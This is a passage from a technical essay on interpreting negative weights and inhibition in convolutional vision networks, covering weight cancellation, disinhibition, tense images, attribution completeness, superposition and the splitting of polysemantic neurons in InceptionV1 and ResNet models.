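which equals $|s - r|$. The source $s$ has weights of +1 and −1 to the two intermediate neurons, and both of those have weights of +1 to $t$. Multiplying out gives $1 - 1 = 0$, and a reader would conclude that $s$ and $t$ are unconnected. But when $s$ is larger than $r$, raising $s$ raises $t$ by the same amount, and when $s$ is smaller than $r$, raising $s$ lowers $t$ by the same amount. The expanded weight of zero assumes that both intermediate neurons fire together, which is impossible here because their pre-activations are $s - r$ and $r - s$.

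This example also shows that two meanings of "effect" can differ in sign, though they agreed for adjacent layers. Set $r$ to 2 and $s$ to 3, so that $t$ is 1. Raising $s$ slightly raises $t$, so the gradient is positive. Removing $s$ raises $t$ to 2, so the actual effect of $s$ is −1. Both signs are correct because a small change leaves the same intermediate neuron firing, while removing $s$ silences that neuron and turns on the other one.

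Hamblin and colleagues use two toy problems, the absolute value and XOR, where the output should be on if exactly one of two inputs is on. A network can't compute XOR without negative weights. A simple XOR network has an OR neuron, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$, with a weight of +1 to the output, and an AND neuron, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, with a weight of −2. The expanded weight from $x_1$ to the output is $1 - 2 = -1$, which looks inhibitory. But when only $x_1$ is on, the AND neuron outputs 0 and $x_1$ is the sole cause of the output. $x_1$ inhibits the output only when $x_2$ is also on.

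### Boundary detectors

The cancelling example roughly describes how mixed3b:345 detects a vertical boundary. Let $s$ be the activity of the fine-texture neuron conv2d2:89 just to the left of a line, and $r$ its activity just to the right. Some high-low frequency detectors in mixed3a respond to finer texture on the left, roughly $\mathrm{ReLU}(s - r)$, and others to finer texture on the right, roughly $\mathrm{ReLU}(r - s)$. Mixed3b:345 has strong positive weights from both kinds, so the expanded weights from conv2d2:89 cancel on both sides of the line.

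In a photograph of a bird with sharp feathers on the left and a blurred background on the right, more fine texture on the left excites mixed3b:345, and more on the right inhibits it. Flipping the photograph reverses both effects. The expanded map is close to the average of the effects in the two photographs, so it doesn't describe either one.

In the real circuit, the high-low frequency detectors also take input from low-frequency neurons, with the opposite signs, and have their own biases and bottlenecks. Mixed3b:345 also responds to edges, colour contrasts and the ends of lines. These complications mean that the cancellation need not be exact, but they don't restore the connection missing from the diagram.

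Other neurons probably resemble mixed3b:345 in this respect. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* ranks the neurons of mixed3b by the size of their weights from all the high-low frequency detectors, and eight of the top 20 help detect boundaries of some kind. The article shows four object boundary detectors, each with similar weights from high-low frequency detectors of the same orientation, whichever side has the finer texture. The same cancellation should occur in all four, so the expanded weights are likely to be least informative about the network's main use of high-low frequency detectors.

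Expanded weights are more useful when the paths agree in sign. Mixed3b:208 responds to an absence of colour in the centre of its window, and takes input from several mixed3a neurons that compare colour with black and white. *Visualizing Weights* multiplies out these connections and finds a simple pattern one layer further back, in which colour in the centre inhibits the neuron. That makes sense if each of the main paths contains one positive and one negative weight, since the products are then all negative and add up instead of cancelling.

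Skipping a bottleneck can therefore be reasonable, but the high-low frequency detectors are among the best understood neurons in the network, so a reader can go through them one layer at a time and see both halves of the circuit without losing anything.

### Two negative weights in a row

A source can also increase a target's activation by inhibiting something that inhibits the target, which neuroscientists call disinhibition. The product of two negative weights is positive, so an expanded weight map shows this path as excitation.

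The minimum of two numbers, another example that Shrikumar and colleagues use, shows how the path depends on the neuron in the middle:

$$t = i_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(i_1 - i_2) = \min(i_1, i_2).$$

Here $i_2$ has no direct connection to $t$, but it inhibits the middle neuron, which inhibits $t$. When $i_1$ is 5, raising $i_2$ from 0 to 3 lowers the middle neuron's activation from 5 to 2 and raises $t$ from 0 to 3. Once $i_2$ reaches 5, the middle neuron is silent, and raising $i_2$ further has no effect on $t$.

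Removal again gives a different answer from the gradient. With $i_2$ at 6, its gradient is zero because it has already silenced the middle neuron, but removing it would turn that neuron back on and take $t$ from 5 to 0. Taking the gradient of the target's pre-activation doesn't help this time, since the silent neuron is in the middle of the path. The full effect of a disinhibiting source depends on whether the middle neuron would fire without it.

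Olah and colleagues describe mutual inhibition between the left-facing and right-facing dog-head pathways. Part of the mechanism should be that evidence for a left-facing head both excites a later left-facing neuron directly and inhibits a right-facing neuron that would otherwise inhibit it. If a photograph clearly shows a dog facing left, the right-facing neuron may have nothing to excite it, and then only the direct path matters. The indirect path, called disinhibition, matters on images with some evidence for both directions. An expanded weight adds both paths on every image, so it would overstate the connection when only the direct path matters.

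The double boundary detector mixed3b:314 is another likely case. It has strong negative weights from some high-low frequency detectors. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* interprets these weights as checking that an object continues where a boundary might have been. Fine texture inhibits a high-low frequency detector when it appears on the side where that detector responds to smoothness. Because the detector's weight to mixed3b:314 is also negative, the texture looks excitatory for mixed3b:314. But on a patch of clear sky, the texture would have no effect by this route, because the high-low frequency detector is already inactive.

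### Using gradients in place of expanded weights

*Visualizing Weights* mentions some remedies for cases like mixed3b:345 but does not develop them. One is to find the largest achievable gradient from the source to the target, which shows whether the source can ever excite the target, and how strongly. For fine texture on the left of the simplified boundary detector, this gradient is +1, even though the expanded weight is 0. The article mentions only excitation, but the most negative achievable gradient, here −1, shows the same for inhibition.

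The sum of the positive products and the sum of the negative products give quick bounds on the largest and smallest possible gradients. The true extremes may be closer to zero because some combinations of intermediate neurons can't fire together. Even an achievable gradient may require an image unlike any photograph, so finding the extremes can establish that a connection exists but not that it matters in practice.

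The gradient on a single example gives only the direction in which a small change in the source would move the target on that image. This is enough to distinguish the bird photograph from its mirror image, but not to predict what removing the source would do. A gradient of zero doesn't show that the source has no effect, as B showed between adjacent layers.

The remaining suggestion is to collect gradients over many examples and factor them into a few recurring patterns. The patterns show how many different ways the source acts on the target, and on which images each one applies. Averaging the gradients would not work, because opposite effects can cancel. In the simplified boundary detector, the gradient with respect to $(s, r)$ is $(+1, -1)$ on some images and $(-1, +1)$ on others. If both kinds are equally common, the average is $(0, 0)$, the same as the expanded weights.

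A factorization that allows only positive amounts of each pattern would keep the two cases separate. If negative amounts are allowed, a single pattern covers both cases, and the reader has to notice that it occurs with both signs. The choice of gradient also matters. Mixed3b:379 is off on most image patches, so the gradient of its output is zero there and those patches would contribute nothing to the factorization. The gradient of its pre-activation would be nonzero on most of them, but many of the patterns this added would describe inhibition of a neuron that would not have fired anyway.

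## Finding the images on which inhibition matters

Researchers usually find out what excites a neuron by looking at the images that make it fire most. The images that push its pre-activation furthest below zero are a poor guide to inhibition, because the ReLU passes the same zero to later layers whether the pre-activation is −5 or −900.

Training also gives little meaning to how far a pre-activation falls below zero. If a curve detector wrongly fires on a dog's ear, training can correct it. But once the pre-activation on the ear is well below zero, small changes to the detector's incoming weights no longer affect the network's output, so training on that image doesn't push the value down further. The distance below zero is therefore mostly a by-product of weights learned from other images.

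Some biological neurons don't have this problem. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* reports that many neurons in the macaque visual cortex fire at a raised baseline rate, so an image that suppresses them visibly lowers their firing.

### Can people recognise an inhibiting image?

Hamblin and colleagues tested how well 48 participants could make sense of the two extremes, using 15 features from each of the layers conv2d0, mixed4a and mixed5a. People could pick out the most exciting image in all three layers. They were significantly better at picking out the most inhibiting image in conv2d0 than in either later layer.

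The layer conv2d0 is probably different because its inputs are pixels, which can be negative once the network has subtracted an average brightness. If an image patch $x$ contributes $w \cdot x$ to a neuron's pre-activation, the patch $-x$, with light and dark swapped, contributes $-w \cdot x$. The opposite of a light-to-dark edge is therefore a dark-to-light edge, which a person can easily recognise.

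In later layers the inputs have passed through ReLUs and can't be negative, so an exciting pattern has no such mirror image. The strongest inhibition comes from images that activate many inputs with negative weights at once. Those inputs may respond to different things, so there is no reason to expect the images to share a theme.

The participants succeeded with exciting images, so it's unlikely that they just found the features of mixed4a and mixed5a too obscure. The strongly inhibiting images may still have something in common that people don't notice, and 45 features are a small sample of the network's neurons.

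### Silence with and without inhibition

A neuron can be silent because inhibition stopped it from firing or because nothing excited it in the first place. For adjacent layers, it is easy to separate these cases. Let $E$ be the sum of all the positive contributions to a neuron's pre-activation on an image, $I$ the size of all the negative contributions together, and $b$ the bias. Then

$$z = b + E - I.$$

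Without any inhibition, the pre-activation would be $b + E$. If the neuron is off on this image, the inhibition as a whole has therefore lowered its output by $\mathrm{ReLU}(b + E)$. When $b + E$ is positive, this equals

$$b + E = I - |z|.$$

So the distance below zero is the part of the inhibition that had no effect on the output. The table shows three invented images on which a neuron with a bias of −20 outputs zero.

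| Image | Excitation $E$ | Inhibition $I$ | Pre-activation | Output without inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear sky | 0 | 0 | −20 | 0 |
| Dense texture | 30 | 900 | −890 | 10 |
| Two conflicting curves | 400 | 390 | −10 | 380 |

A search for the most inhibited image would pick the dense texture, where 890 of the 900 units of inhibition change nothing. The inhibition on the image with two curves is less than half as strong, but without it the neuron would fire at 380. A ranking by pre-activation would make the two-curve image the least inhibited of the three, because its pre-activation is 10 higher than the clear sky's.

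Hamblin and colleagues call images that both strongly excite and strongly inhibit the same neuron maximally tense images. These are the images to study to find out what the negative weights are for.

### How to find tense images

The search starts with a target neuron and an earlier layer. For each neuron $i$ in the earlier layer, at each position, one computes the attribution to the target's pre-activation:

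$$\alpha_i = a_i\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_i}.$$

The next step is to add up the positive and negative attributions separately:

$$S^+ = \sum_i \max(0, \alpha_i), \qquad S^- = \sum_i \min(0, \alpha_i).$$

If the two layers are adjacent, $S^+$ equals $E$ and $S^-$ equals $-I$. If there are ReLUs between them, the sums can miss inhibition that acts by keeping an intermediate neuron's output at zero.

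Finally, Hamblin and colleagues keep the images whose pre-activation lies between half a standard deviation below zero and zero, and look among them for images where both sums are large. Restricting the pre-activation this way removes images like the dense texture. It also means that inhibition can be large only if large excitation (or a large bias) offsets it, since the pre-activation is nearly fixed.

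The condition also removes every image on which the neuron fires. The remaining images are easy to interpret because inhibition was enough to switch the neuron off in each of them. But when a neuron does fire, any inhibition from the previous layer still lowers its output. A negative weight that often halves a neuron's response but seldom switches it off could matter a great deal to the network and be missing from the collection.

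### Do the two sums add up?

The split is only informative if $S^+ + S^-$ is close to the quantity it is supposed to explain. Otherwise, that quantity depends on something the attributions leave out. Hamblin and colleagues checked this for 20 class logits, the scores a classifier gives to its categories before turning them into probabilities. At most of the network's layers, the sum of the attributions tracked the logits almost perfectly. It tracked them poorly at the pixels and in networks with batch normalisation, a step that rescales each channel using averages collected during training.

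A result in Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, largely explains this pattern. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. It follows that gradient times input, added up over all the inputs, equals the output exactly. With biases, the equation needs another term:

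$$z = \sum_i a_i\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_i} + \sum_k b_k\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial b_k},$$

where $k$ runs over every bias between the earlier layer and the target, including the target's own. The target's own bias is the same on every image, so it shifts the total without making it track the target any less closely. The other biases are more troublesome, since each one counts only when the signal from its neuron can get through to the target, and that changes from image to image. The further back one computes the attributions, the more of these biases there are, and at the pixels the second sum contains all of them.

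Batch normalisation makes the second sum larger. It subtracts a stored average from each channel, which acts as an additional bias that doesn't appear among the network's bias parameters. Srinivas and Fleuret observed that these implicit biases are often much larger than the explicit ones in practical networks.

InceptionV1's local response normalisation may add to the gap at the pixels, because its output isn't proportional to its input. With the constants given earlier, a channel with an activation of 200 whose neighbours are at zero comes out at 81.6, but gradient times activation assigns it only 27.2 and leaves the other 54.4 unassigned. This problem doesn't arise between mixed3a and mixed3b, since both normalisation layers come before mixed3a.

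Srinivas and Fleuret propose restoring the missing amount by adding the bias terms back in. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the sum then equals the whole output, not the difference between the output and the network's output for an input of zero. In a study of inhibition, some of the explanation therefore goes to biases, which excite or inhibit the target but don't belong to any earlier neuron.

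The check on class logits gives encouraging but indirect evidence about neurons in the middle of the network. A path from mixed3a to a curve detector in mixed3b crosses only one intermediate ReLU, so the method can miss few biases, and the total should be at least as accurate there as it is for logits many layers away. However, a correct total doesn't guarantee that the excitation and inhibition are each correct. If the method overstated both by 300, the total would be unchanged, but an unremarkable image would look tense.

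### Tense images for a curve detector

For mixed3b:379, Hamblin and colleagues found some tense images in which excitation and inhibition come from different parts of the picture. These images are fairly easy to read, because one can see which part excites the neuron and which inhibits it. The weight maps would also lead us to expect this separation in a patch that contains one arc of the preferred orientation and one of the opposing orientation.

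In other tense images, the excitation and inhibition come from the same place, so cropping can't separate them. For example, a nearly straight contour might activate both a line detector with a positive weight and an opposing curve detector with a negative one. A person sees the contour as a single thing, but the network detects two of its properties separately.

To show these properties separately, Hamblin and colleagues generate "attribution inversions". Inverting a representation means optimizing a synthetic image until it produces a chosen pattern inside the network. They do this once for the positive attributions of a photograph and once for the negative ones. One image shows what excited the neuron and the other shows what inhibited it, even where the two overlapped in the photograph.

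Synthetic images can be persuasive without being accurate, so the paper includes a sanity check. When the inversions are fed back into the network, the positive ones excite the target neuron and the negative ones inhibit it. This rules out the worst failure, a picture that looks like an explanation but has no effect on the neuron. It is weaker evidence that the picture matches the original photograph, because the optimization might have exaggerated an inhibiting pattern that was barely present there.

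A single tense image could also be a fluke. The paper's other visualization, the attribution atlas, gives an overview of the ways images excite or inhibit one neuron, which is much the same purpose as that of the factored gradients *Visualizing Weights* suggests. An atlas is useful for mixed3b:379 because "inhibited by curves of the wrong orientation" covers a wide range of orientations, and the neuron may rely on different inputs to reject different ones. But if the neuron's pre-activation is far below zero on most of the images in the atlas, many of the inhibitory patterns it shows will never have changed the neuron's output.

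### Inhibition that a network needs

The small XOR network described earlier gives a simple example of a tense input. Its OR neuron has a weight of +1 to the output, and its AND neuron has a weight of −2.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Excitation from OR | Inhibition from AND | Pre-activation of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | −2 | 0 |

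The output neuron's pre-activation is exactly zero for both (0, 0) and (1, 1). Only the separate sums of excitation and inhibition distinguish the two cases. Both sums are zero for (0, 0), while for (1, 1) they are nonzero and cancel. Removing the AND neuron would leave the network's output for (0, 0) unchanged but change its output for (1, 1) from 0 to 2.

The example also shows that the results depend strongly on the layer at which one computes the attributions. At (1, 1), the gradient of the output's pre-activation with respect to each input is $1 - 2 = -1$, so each input has an attribution of −1. The positive sum is now 0 and the negative sum is −2. The input no longer looks tense, because the excitation and inhibition partly cancel within each input. The total of −2 is also wrong, since the pre-activation is 0. The missing +2 is the AND neuron's bias of −1 multiplied by its weight of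 −2, which is the bias term in Srinivas and Fleuret's equation.

No choice of positive weights could replace the AND neuron's negative weight. Wang, Powell and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Why do networks have inhibitory/negative connections?* If no weight is negative and the activation function never decreases, as with a ReLU, then raising an input can never lower an output. The output for (1, 1) must therefore be at least as high as the output for (1, 0). XOR requires 0 for (1, 1) and 1 for (1, 0), so the network's error is at least 0.5 on one of them. The proof holds for networks of any size, with any biases. They also show that a network with three hidden neurons can compute XOR once one hidden neuron's outgoing weight is made negative.

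The proof extends to convolutional layers, max pooling and connections that skip layers. It doesn't quite cover InceptionV1, because local response normalisation can also lower activations. The proof establishes that a network of this kind needs some negative weights to compute certain functions, but it gives no reason to think that any particular negative weight in a trained network is needed for that.

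Wang and colleagues also prove that a network without negative weights can't pick out a class of inputs that another class encloses on all sides. This result bears more directly on feature detectors, because a selective neuron has to do roughly that. A curve detector should fire for arcs near one orientation and stop firing when the arc turns too far in either direction, and presumably also when the curve becomes much tighter or flatter. With positive weights alone, more activity in the earlier layer could never lower the neuron's activation.

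In the conference abstract *Diverse visual feature selectivity is enabled through inhibitory feature surrounds*, Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2024) propose a theory along these lines. They object to explanations that describe a feature only as a sum of parts, such as a rabbit detector built from legs, ears and eyes. Such explanations leave out negative weights, which make up half of the learned weights in a typical deep network. The theory is that inhibition gives a feature an "inhibitory surround" that keeps its excitatory response selective. The term comes from vision science, where a neuron's surround is usually a region of the image, but here it seems to mean other features, such as the patterns that share some of a rabbit's parts.

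If this is right, the most informative inhibiting images should be near misses that would make the neuron fire if its negative weights were removed. Such images are tense by definition. The abstract mentions virtual lesioning experiments, which disable inhibitory connections, as support for the theory, along with a visualization technique that targets the surround. It gives no effect sizes, so the theory is a plausible account of what inhibition is for, but there is little public evidence so far on how much of a typical neuron's selectivity depends on inhibition.

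### Cancellation inside a neuron's total

Tension can disappear from the attributions in cases other than XOR. Each attribution is a net figure, and summing attributions over positions can cancel excitation against inhibition again. If a channel excites the target by 50 at the left of the image and inhibits it by 50 at the right, summing its attributions before splitting them by sign gives zero excitation and zero inhibition.

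This would hide a lot in early layers. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, measured how the channels of ResNet-50 contribute to the network's top class score on 50,000 ImageNet images. They separated positive from negative contributions at each position before summing. In the early layers, channels with large positive contributions also tended to have large negative ones, and this correlation weakened with depth. They suggest this may be because neighbouring edges and textures tend to resemble each other, and early channels need both signs to remove the redundancy. They also warn that the sign of a contribution reflects its net effect on the network's output, not the sign of any weight. An early channel with an excitatory weight to the next layer may well lower the final score.

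Splitting by position still leaves cancellation between paths. A source neuron may excite one intermediate neuron and inhibit another, and its attribution adds the two effects. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) calculates a separate contribution for each path by multiplying the gradients along it and accumulating the product as the input changes gradually from a baseline to the image. The contributions of all the paths through a neuron add up exactly to that neuron's contribution.

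Liu and colleagues applied this to a network that recognises handwritten digits and has three hidden layers of 128 neurons. One neuron in the first hidden layer was active on images of the digit 3 but contributed almost nothing to the score for 3. Many of the 16,384 paths from this neuron to that score were strong, but the excitatory and inhibitory ones nearly cancelled. For some other scores, the second-layer neurons' totals were nearly all of one sign, although the individual paths through those neurons contained much more of both excitation and inhibition. The cancellation looked similar whether the baseline was a black, grey, white or average image, so it doesn't seem to be an artefact of that choice. But they selected this neuron because it was often active and contributed little, so other neurons may show less cancellation.

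Splitting contributions more finely never decreases either sum, because netting a positive number against a negative one removes the same amount from both sides. The tension measured at a single layer is therefore a lower bound. If $S^+$ and $S^-$ are both large, the image contains at least that much opposition, as far as the gradients capture it. Small sums don't rule out strong opposing paths, since these may cancel before the layer's attributions are added up.

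### How often inhibition decides the output

Maximally tense images are extreme by design, so they may not represent the inhibition that a neuron receives on ordinary photographs. Oikarinen and Weng found that the images that most activate a neuron are similarly unrepresentative, accounting for little of its total impact.

The share of silent patches on which mixed3b:379 would have fired without inhibition would show how often its negative weights decide whether it fires. If the share is close to zero, they seldom do, however striking the best examples are, whereas a share of a third would mean that they account for much of the neuron's selectivity. The calculation takes little compute, since it only requires comparing $b + E$ with zero on each patch, using the bottleneck neurons as the inputs so that the layers are adjacent.

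Some conflict between inputs is just interference between features in superposition, which produces the same combination of large positive and large negative attributions as a maximally tense image. For instance, a wheel may excite a dog detector through a neuron that also responds to snouts, while negative weights from other neurons cancel that excitation. The attributions alone can't distinguish this kind of inhibition from inhibition that rejects an image that nearly matches the feature. Hamblin and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and explore it with an absolute-value toy model and a measure of uniqueness.

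## Checking whether the input neuron has more than one meaning

When a negative weight only cancels excitation from an input neuron with more than one meaning, its sign correctly describes how one neuron affects another, but not how the things the neurons represent are related.

Suppose the neuron mixed4e:55, which responds to both cats and cars, has a weight of −0.5 to a neuron in the next layer. An activation of 10 then lowers the second neuron's pre-activation by 5, whether a cat or a car caused the activation. The weight can't be excitatory for cats and inhibitory for cars, even if that would help the network most.

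The weight is even harder to interpret when the target neuron also has several meanings. Olah and colleagues count 25 connections between two neurons with five meanings each, and all 25 have to share one sign. Perhaps training made the weight large because of only one of these pairs of meanings, and the other 24 connections are side effects. If some of those 24 are harmful, the network has to correct them through other neurons, and the signs of the correcting weights make sense only as corrections.

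A neuron can have several triggers without causing this problem. InceptionV1's pose-invariant dog head detectors take input from both the left-facing and right-facing pathways. Olah and colleagues call such neurons multifaceted, and treat polysemantic neurons as the special case in which the triggers are unrelated. A negative weight from a pose-invariant detector still clearly means that dog heads facing either way inhibit the target neuron.

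### A cat neuron that seems to inhibit a car neuron

Suppose neuron 1 fires for cats and for cars, and neuron 2 fires for cats only. A car-related target has weights of +2 on neuron 1 and −2 on neuron 2, and no bias. Each cat or car adds 1 to the activation of any neuron that responds to it.

| Image | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Target's output | Output without neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
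| Car | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Cat and car | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

A cat's net effect on the target is zero, because the −2 only cancels the excitation that a cat causes through neuron 1. The target therefore responds to cars and ignores cats. Someone who read the −2 alone would wrongly conclude that cats inhibit the target, perhaps because a cat is evidence against a car.

The mistake is to infer "cats inhibit the target" from "the cat neuron inhibits the target", and removing neuron 2 doesn't expose it. Removing the neuron raises the target's output on the cat image from 0 to 2, so neuron 2 does inhibit the target, by exactly as much as its weight suggests. The cat image also looks like a maximally tense image, with 2 units of excitation and 2 of inhibition.

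To take that step properly, we need to know how strongly each input neuron responds to each thing. If $r_{k,f}$ is the activation of neuron $k$ when only feature $f$ is present, the feature's net effect on the target's pre-activation is

$$e_f = \sum_k w_k\, r_{k,f}.$$

For cats this is $2 - 2 = 0$, and for cars it is $2$. The weights $w_k$ are in the network's files, but measuring the responses $r_{k,f}$ requires images.

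Even a negative net effect doesn't establish that the network treats cats as evidence against cars. If the weight on neuron 2 were −3, a cat would bring the pre-activation to −1, and the ReLU would still output zero. The more negative weight would change the output only on images with both a cat and a car, from 2 to 1. If such images are rare, training would do little to correct this, so the net effect of −1 may be a cancellation that went slightly too far.

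It helps to check what excites the target on the tense image. When a negative weight suppresses the response to a near miss, the excitation comes from something that resembles the target's feature, such as an arc at slightly the wrong angle for a curve detector. Nothing in the cat picture resembles a car, and the excitation comes through a neuron that responds to both cats and cars.

### Interference in small networks

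Hamblin and colleagues tested whether superposition produces this pattern by training networks small enough that they knew the right answer in advance. Each network has a single hidden layer of ReLU neurons and has to output the absolute value of each of six input numbers. An exact solution uses 12 hidden neurons, one for the positive values and one for the negative values of each input. They trained networks with 12, 10, 8 and 6 hidden neurons. Each input was zero 99% of the time during training, so features could share neurons with little added error. For each size, they trained from 1,000 random starting points and kept the best network, so the results describe good solutions rather than typical ones.

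They then switched on one input at a time, once with a positive value and once with a negative one, and measured the excitation and inhibition that reached each of the six outputs from the hidden layer. With 12 hidden neurons, the active input excited its own output and sent nothing to the other five. As the hidden layer shrank, more excitation and inhibition reached the other outputs. The networks still gave roughly the right answers on these tests, since excitation exceeded inhibition only at the correct output.

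The five irrelevant outputs are like the car-related target when a cat is present. They receive excitation that should not activate them, and inhibition cancels it. A researcher who didn't know what the network computes might take the inhibition as evidence that one input counts against another, although all six are independent in the task.

The cancellation works less well when several inputs are active together. The 12-neuron network made no errors on any combination of inputs, but the error of the smaller networks grew with the number of active features. In an image classifier, interference would therefore do the most harm in cluttered scenes.

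Hamblin and colleagues repeated the experiment with XOR, using six independent pairs of inputs. In the 12-neuron network, switching on both members of a pair produced the necessary excitation from OR and inhibition from AND at the correct output, and nothing at the others. In the narrower networks, excitation and inhibition also appeared at the irrelevant outputs. The attributions looked the same for inhibition that computes XOR and inhibition that suppresses interference, so telling them apart required knowing the task.

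Results from toy models of this kind need careful interpretation. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* examines a network that appeared to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons. Its advantage depended on an unintended mixing of the inputs in the training targets, and disappeared without it. This explanation doesn't apply to the absolute-value networks, because each of their targets depends on only one input. Those networks show that interference can produce large opposing attributions, but they can't show how much of the inhibition in InceptionV1 comes from interference.

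### Do the same images affect many neurons?

Nobody has a list of InceptionV1's true features, so Hamblin and colleagues looked for an indirect sign of superposition. If a feature were spread evenly over every neuron in a layer, it would both excite and inhibit almost every neuron in the next layer whenever it was present, because almost all of those neurons have both positive and negative incoming weights. Features in superposition should therefore produce large attributions in many targets on the same images.

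They measured this with a uniqueness score. For each of $n$ neurons in a layer, one selects a set $X_i$ of $m$ images by some rule. The score is the number of distinct images divided by the number of selections:

$$U = \frac{\left|\bigcup_{i=1}^{n} X_i\right|}{nm}.$$

With 20 neurons and 100 images each, there are 2,000 selections. If no image appears twice, $U$ is 1. If all 20 neurons have the same 100 images, $U$ is 100/2,000, or 0.05.

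Hamblin and colleagues computed the uniqueness score for 20 random neurons in each of several InceptionV1 layers. When they selected the images that activated each neuron most, uniqueness stayed close to 1 at every depth. When they selected the images with the largest total attribution from the preceding layer, counting excitation and inhibition alike, uniqueness fell substantially in the deeper layers. They had predicted this difference between early and deeper layers, because early features such as edges are too common for superposition to work well.

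Inhibition must account for much of the attribution on most of the shared images. Leaving biases aside, if an image had one of the largest total attributions for a neuron and all of it was excitation, the image would also be among those that activate the neuron most. But the lists of images that activate each neuron most hardly overlap.

The obvious alternative is that these images simply contain many features, each with its own neuron. The arithmetic makes this hard to dismiss. Between adjacent layers, the total attribution is

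$$\sum_i |\alpha_i| = \sum_i |w_i|\, a_i.$$

If the activity is spread over many input neurons and the targets have weights of broadly similar size, this sum is roughly proportional to the earlier layer's total activity for every target. The images that make the layer most active will then top every neuron's list. This happens whether one feature activates 50 neurons or 50 features activate one neuron each.

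Hamblin and colleagues also ranked images by the square root of the summed squares, which gives a lower score to activity spread over many neurons. If all the weights have size 1, one neuron at 100 and a hundred neurons at 1 both have a total attribution of 100, but the square-root measure gives 100 and 10. This ranking raised uniqueness somewhat, as expected under either explanation.

Their main argument against the alternative is that the images among the top 100 for at least 15 of the 20 neurons tended to show one salient thing, such as a dog's face, a bird or an emergency vehicle, rather than a jumble of objects. This is suggestive, but the network can detect many features in what a person sees as one thing. InceptionV1 has so many neurons for parts of dogs that a close-up of a dog's face may activate dozens of them, each with a single meaning.

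The emergency vehicles are harder to explain that way, because the network is known to spread its car feature over neurons that mostly respond to dogs. The trend with depth also favours superposition somewhat, since a busy texture activates many edge detectors and could have produced the same overlap in early layers. But later layers have more input channels, which would make the sums more alike across targets, and neurons in the same branch may share a bottleneck. Superposition probably accounts for part of the overlap, but we can't tell how much from the uniqueness score.

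One could make progress by checking which input neurons carry the attribution on a shared image. If a dog's face acts mainly through neurons that respond only to parts of dogs, the image just contains many features. If it acts through neurons that also respond strongly to images of cars or buildings, superposition is the better explanation.

Shu (2026), in *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, found cancellation on a larger scale at the final layer. Shu sends each channel's activation backwards through a frozen classifier to produce a picture, then adds up the pictures using the weights for the predicted class. Across four classifiers, the pictures from positively weighted channels and those from negatively weighted channels both contained the background as well as the bird or pet. When Shu added the two together, much more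 of what remained was in the foreground. The negative weights seem to cancel content the channels share, so it would be wrong to read them as evidence against whatever the negative picture shows. However, Shu calibrated the method by training it to reconstruct whole images, and a scene can appear in a channel's picture without much affecting the channel's activation.

### Separating the meanings by their inputs

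A neuron that fires for two unrelated things usually gets its excitation from different inputs in each case. Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) use this to test for polysemantic neurons in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*. They find a neuron that matters for two image classes and average the attributions of its inputs over the images of each class. If the cosine similarity between the two lists of averages is below 0.5, they count the neuron as polysemantic.

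Neuron 1660 in the penultimate layer of ResNet-50 matters for both "digital clock" and "cauliflower", and its similarity of 0.47 is only just under the threshold. Hesse and colleagues split it by making two copies and deleting from each the incoming weights that mainly served the other class. The split still worked well. On new images, one copy closely followed the original for clocks and barely responded to cauliflowers, and the other did the reverse. Across all the neurons they split in this layer, each copy had 114% to 125% of the original activation on its own class and a slightly negative activation on the other.

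The test depends on class labels, so it suits late layers better than early ones. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) doesn't use labels. It takes the image positions that activate a neuron most, multiplies each input's activation by its weight, and groups positions with similar patterns of contributions, using the data to determine the number of groups. It then divides the neuron's incoming weights among subunits, one per group, that sum exactly to the original pre-activation. In DINOv2, a vision transformer, one-concept descriptions predicted the activations of these subunits about three times as well as those of the original neurons.

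This would help with the cat and car example. Splitting neuron 1 gives a cat part and a car part, which both have the same weight of +2 to the target because the target still receives their sum through a single weight. The reader can then see that the cat part's +2 and neuron 2's −2 cancel.

The method is less informative about incoming negative weights because it uses positions where the neuron fires most strongly, and many inhibitory inputs are likely to be silent there. If an input contributes nothing to any group, there is no evidence of which meaning it serves, so the method divides its weight equally among the subunits. Grouping the contributions on tense images instead might show what the negative weights are for. Bağcı and colleagues have so far applied the method only to linear layers and 1x1 convolutions, which leaves out the 3x3 and 5x5 weight maps that matter most in InceptionV1.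 The method might also split a pose-invariant dog detector into left-facing and right-facing parts, since those have different inputs too. Someone therefore still has to judge whether the groups are unrelated.

### Checks before trusting a sign

Before interpreting a negative weight, it helps to look at images from the input neuron's whole activation range, not just those that activate it most. *Feature Visualization* recommends this, and also describes optimizing several images at once with a penalty for similarity. For mixed4e:55, this produced images of cats, foxes and cars. The penalty can introduce unrelated details, such as stray eyes, so real photographs are still needed.

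Labels based on a neuron's top images can quickly stop fitting as activation falls. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), which introduces an automatic method for labelling neurons, reports that its labels fit the top 0.1% of images well, but that the top 1% and 5% often showed things only slightly related to the label. Labels for colours and other simple properties still fit better than labels for objects. This may partly be because the image collection had too few examples of each object to fill the top 5%.

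In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) divided each neuron's nonzero activations into five ranges and labelled each range separately. They inspected 128 neurons from the last layer of ResNet18 and judged that about 85% had unrelated meanings somewhere in their range. One neuron's labels included windmills, closets and amusement parks. Mu and Andreas had earlier estimated the share at 31%, but they looked only at the highest activations.

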